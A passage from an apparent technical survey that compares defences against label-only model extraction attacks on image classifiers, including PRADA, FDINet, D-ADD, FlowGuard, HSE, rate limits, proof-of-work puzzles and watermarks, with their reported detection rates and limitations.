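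On MNIST, PRADA detected the attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries and a variant designed by PRADA's own inventors after 130 to 140. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, most alarms came after 430 to 550 queries. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues went undetected for more than 5,000 queries because it began with random points and changed its method only later.

At these settings, at most 0.6% of the blocks of 50 honest queries raised a false alarm. But the variant attack escaped detection on GTSRB unless the provider used a stricter threshold. That threshold caused many false alarms for a customer who sent successive photographs of the same road sign from an approaching car.

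Most of these attacks began with real images, and PRADA raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched to altered ones. A data-free attacker makes no such switch. Later tests on CIFAR-10 disagree about whether PRADA detects generated images:

- Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, found that it flagged 30% of DFME's batches of 500 queries and 36% of honest batches, so it was no better than guessing.
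- Schwarzer and colleagues found that it detected 84% of MAZE's queries and 83% of DisGUIDE's, with no false alarms.

PRADA also failed to distinguish an attacker's photographs from honest queries. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set it to accept 95% of honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it accepted 95.5% of an attacker's CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Features inside the victim

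The provider can also look at how the victim processes an image. FDINet, the detector by Yao and colleagues, compares each query with typical training images, called anchors. For CIFAR-10, the provider chose 100 anchors per class from the images that the victim classified most confidently. If the victim labels a query x "cat", the provider measures its distance from every cat anchor aⱼ in five of the victim's layers:

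Iⱼˡ = ‖Vˡ(x) − Vˡ(aⱼ)‖

Here Vˡ is the output of layer l. A small classifier labels the resulting list of 500 distances normal or suspicious. The provider trains this classifier on its own images and on outside images. FDINet raises an alarm if the classifier labels about half of an account's last 50 queries suspicious.

With batches of 50 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, FDINet detected DFME every time and DaST 98% of the time, with false alarms on 1.7% to 1.8% of honest batches. With batches of 500, it detected both every time with no false alarms. The lower false-alarm rate matters for large customers, because 50,000 honest pictures fill 1,000 batches of 50, and a rate of 1.7% would produce 17 false alarms.

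FDINet had more trouble detecting photographs, which Knockoff Nets uses as queries, than the generated images used by DFME. It recognised 80% of Knockoff Nets batches when each held 50 queries, and 90% when each held 500. Yao and colleagues then altered the images to make their features look more like those of training images, using a public network in place of the victim. Detection of Knockoff Nets fell to between 32% and 51%, but DFME was still detected every time. Altering the images this way also required a few of the victim's own training images.

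D-ADD, the detector by Mei and colleagues, reduces the number of queries further. It keeps the features of an account's last 16 or 32 images, groups them by label, and compares each group with the training images of that class. For class c, the difference is:

d_c = ‖μ_train − μ_query‖² + tr[Σ_train + Σ_query − 2(Σ_train Σ_query)^½]

The first term compares the average features μ, and the second compares their spread and correlations, recorded in the covariance matrices Σ. The provider weights each class's difference by that class's share of the queries and adds up the results. One attack image may resemble a training image by chance, but 16 consecutive ones rarely all will. If the total is too high, the API returns a random label.

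When Mei and colleagues set D-ADD to accept 95% of honest CIFAR-10 queries, it missed 0.03% of an attacker's CIFAR-100 photographs. A detector based on the victim's confidence in each image missed 34%. In a harder test, honest customers sent pictures from STL-10, which has mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but different photographs, and D-ADD missed 3% to 6% of the attacker's queries. These settings still flag 5% of honest queries, and if the provider answered those with random labels, the answers would usually be wrong.

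A provider can also train its own clone on each customer's queries and raise an alarm when that clone gets too good. Yao and colleagues tested this method, called Extraction Monitor. It gave high scores to honest customers and very low ones to DFME and DaST, because an honest customer's photographs are better training material than the images a data-free attacker makes.

The detectors react early relative to the attacks' query budgets. Fifty queries are 2.5% of the smallest budget reported for DiMEx, 0.17% of QEDG's and less than 0.001% of DFMS-HL's. A provider that closed the account at that point would leave the attacker with almost nothing. Yao and colleagues did not include DFMS-HL among their six attacks, but its images, which are based on drawings, should also look unlike the training data.

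### Judging each image separately

FlowGuard, which Schwarzer and colleagues presented in June 2026, ignores accounts and asks how likely each image would be among the provider's own data. The provider trains a continuous normalising flow, a network f that gradually turns random noise into realistic images. The process also runs backwards, from an image x to a noise vector z₀, which gives the image's log-likelihood:

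log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt

The first term measures how probable the noise vector is under a normal distribution. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way. FlowGuard blocks any image with a log-likelihood below a threshold, which the provider sets using honest queries.

In one example with five honest images and five from MAZE, the honest images scored between about 8,500 and 16,900 and the MAZE images between about −1,500 and −1,350. The threshold was 5,000. The main test used 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary CIFAR-10 images for each attack:

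| Detector, one account | MAZE queries detected | DisGUIDE queries detected | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |

FDINet's high false-alarm rate here doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Yao and colleagues. They counted batches, in which one suspicious image has little effect, while the table here is based on single queries. FDINet ranked DisGUIDE's queries as more suspicious than almost all honest ones, so a better threshold would have removed most of the false alarms for that attack. For MAZE, FDINet's ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

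Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for intrusion detectors that look for attacks in power-grid network traffic. They tested it only on CIFAR-10 images, so its performance on network traffic is unknown. The evidence is weak even for images, because they ran each test once and did not include an attacker who tried to make likelier images.

The attacks were also very short, since 200 queries are less than one training round for MAZE or DisGUIDE at the usual settings. If the queries came from the start of each attack, the generators were still untrained and their images were close to noise. Images from a trained generator might be harder to detect.

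Attackers who use photographs from another dataset may also evade detection based on likelihood. Schwarzer and colleagues limit their claims to data-free attacks and cite earlier work showing that likelihood can mislead. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may give house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, because likelihood does not measure whether a picture shows the right kind of object. An attacker could exploit this, since DFMS-HL also works with house numbers as its reference images.

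### Several models and a steady direction

Thesia and Suthar designed a defence called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE) against their own attack, DiMEx, whose Stable Diffusion pictures look more natural than those of a generator trained from scratch. HSE makes two checks:

- **Consensus.** Several small models, each trained on part of the provider's data, label the same image. If too few agree with the main model, HSE flags the query.
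- **Drift.** HSE records how the victim's features h change from one query to the next, v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and averages the cosine similarity between successive changes. A high average means that the queries keep moving in the same direction, as they might if an attacker were gradually improving an image.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – |
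| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% |
| Consensus check only | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Drift check only | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Both checks (HSE) | 21.6% | 1.4% |

Thesia and Suthar don't define "attack success" in their preprint. It could mean the clone's agreement with the victim, the share of queries that escape detection or something else. They don't report a false-alarm rate for honest accounts or the number of queries before an alarm, and they tested HSE only against DiMEx.

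The reasoning behind the drift check is also flawed. Thesia and Suthar assume that an honest customer's pictures are independent and conclude that successive changes have an average similarity of about 0. The average should be about −0.5, because successive changes tend to point in opposite directions. An unusual picture creates a large change when it arrives and a large change back when the next picture replaces it.

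Successive changes within one of DiMEx's clouds of randomly varied pictures should average about −0.5, as they do in honest traffic. The drift check could therefore detect only movement between clouds, and DiMEx's search method, Bayesian optimisation, often jumps between distant regions. This makes it unclear how the check lowered attack success so much.

### Many accounts

An attacker can spread queries across many accounts so that each sends only a few. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by dividing their 200 attack queries among 100 accounts. PRADA detected none of them, because its test needs about a hundred queries from an account and each sent only two. FlowGuard's results did not change, because it evaluates each image separately.

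D-ADD needs a shorter query history than PRADA or FDINet, so an attacker would need more accounts to avoid it. Diao, Gai and colleagues still count it among the detectors that an attacker can defeat by using many accounts (*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, 2026). HSE's drift check also needs a series of queries from the same source, but its consensus check works on single images.

FDINet includes a separate test for colluding accounts. It compares the feature distances from two suspicious accounts and treats the accounts as colluding if it finds no significant difference. This is risky because a statistical test can fail to find a difference when it has too little data. FDINet would then link unrelated accounts.

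Yao and colleagues tested FDINet on 100 simulated accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and report over 91% accuracy. Each account sent 50,000 queries, more than QEDG needs for a whole attack, so the test doesn't show what FDINet can detect when each account sends only a few.

The 91% is also hard to interpret. If it covers all pairs of accounts, a detector that never reported collusion would score at least 96%, because even 20 colluding accounts form only 190 of the 4,950 pairs. If it covers only the colluding accounts, it leaves out honest customers whom FDINet wrongly flagged.

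Companies that sell generative models already face attacks spread across many accounts. Diao and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of large campaigns to copy its models' reasoning, coding and tool use. They propose a defence that uses the same random numbers to answer similar requests from different accounts, so the attacker collects near-duplicate answers while each customer still gets normal variety. This doesn't help an ordinary image classifier, which returns the same label for an image every time.

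An attacker can also hide suspicious queries among ordinary ones. Juuti and colleagues estimated that avoiding PRADA this way would take 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one. For FDINet, Yao and colleagues estimated 1.5 to 4.8 extra queries. Their estimate for DFME on CIFAR-10 was 3.3, which would increase an attack with 8 million useful queries to about 34 million. A strictly data-free attacker also has no ordinary images to send.

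### Time and money

Rate limits and prices apply to every customer, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. The table shows how long five of the attack budgets would take at 10 queries a second, and how much they would cost.

Oracle charges $0.25 per 1,000 images for classification, according to an example in its price list. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the first 1,000 images each month as free, then $4.50 per 1,000 up to 5 million and $1.80 per 1,000 up to 20 million. Google's service finds matching products and is not a general classifier, but its price shows how much rates vary.

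| Queries | Attack | Time | Oracle | Google Cloud, all in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | DiMEx, smallest budget | 3 minutes | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 30,000 | QEDG | 50 minutes | $7.50 | $131 |
| 250,000 | IDEAL | 7 hours | $62.50 | $1,121 |
| 8 million | DFMS-HL or DisGUIDE | 9 days | $2,000 | $27,896 |
| 4,000 million | ZSDB3KD, rough estimate | Almost 13 years | $1 million | Above the listed volumes |

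Only ZSDB3KD is clearly impractical at these rates. Companies might well pay $2,000 or even $28,000 for a good copy of a valuable classifier. The true cost would be higher, because an attacker may need several attempts to find working settings. Hiding the attack among ordinary queries would raise Oracle's $2,000 to about $8,500.

A daily query limit affects large attacks much more than small ones. At 10,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 8 million would take more than two years, while one that needs 30,000 would take three days. Large honest customers would need an exemption, and an attacker with 100 accounts could finish the 8 million queries in eight days.

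### Puzzles for suspicious customers

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues propose making attackers do more computation than honest customers. A customer's computer must solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. Typically, the computer must find a number that produces a certain pattern when a scrambling function is applied to it. This takes many tries, but the provider can check the solution in one step.

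The difficulty of each puzzle depends on how much information the account's queries appear to have revealed. The provider estimates this with PATE, a privacy method in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. An answer generally reveals more when the vote is close, so images near a decision boundary should make an account's puzzles harder.

Suppose a suspicious account has to solve a puzzle that takes 10 seconds of computing before it gets each answer. One processor would then need two and a half years for eight million queries, and three and a half days for 30,000. The attacker can use many processors at once, so the puzzles mainly add a computing bill. The attacker could also keep the puzzles easier by spreading the queries over new accounts.

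Yao and colleagues list this defence as one that doesn't support hard labels. But it delays the answer without changing it, so it should work just as well when the answer is a single label. Unlike the defences that return false labels, it also doesn't make the answers less accurate for honest customers.

### Proving ownership after the theft

If the attack succeeds, the owner can still try to prove that the clone is a copy. A watermark is a secret set of images that the owner trains the victim to label unusually, for example by labelling pictures of cats as "truck" when they contain a certain coloured square. If a suspected clone gives the same labels, it probably learned them from the victim. Dataset inference tests whether the suspected model responds differently to the owner's private training images than to similar images that were not used in training.

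Label-only copying could easily lose a simple watermark. The attacker doesn't know about the coloured square and may never generate an image that contains one, in which case the clone wouldn't learn the unusual behaviour. Thesia and Suthar write that extraction often removes fragile watermarks, but they did not test this. Newer methods tie the watermark to features the victim uses for its normal task, so a clone should learn both together.

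Dataset inference doesn't need a planted signal, but a data-free clone has never trained on the owner's images. Any trace of those images could reach the clone only through the labels the victim gives to generated images.

Diao and colleagues point out that watermarks can support a legal claim but don't prevent copying. To check for a watermark, the owner has to find the clone and query it. That may be possible if a competitor sells access to the clone, but not if an attacker keeps it private and uses it only to prepare images that fool the victim model.
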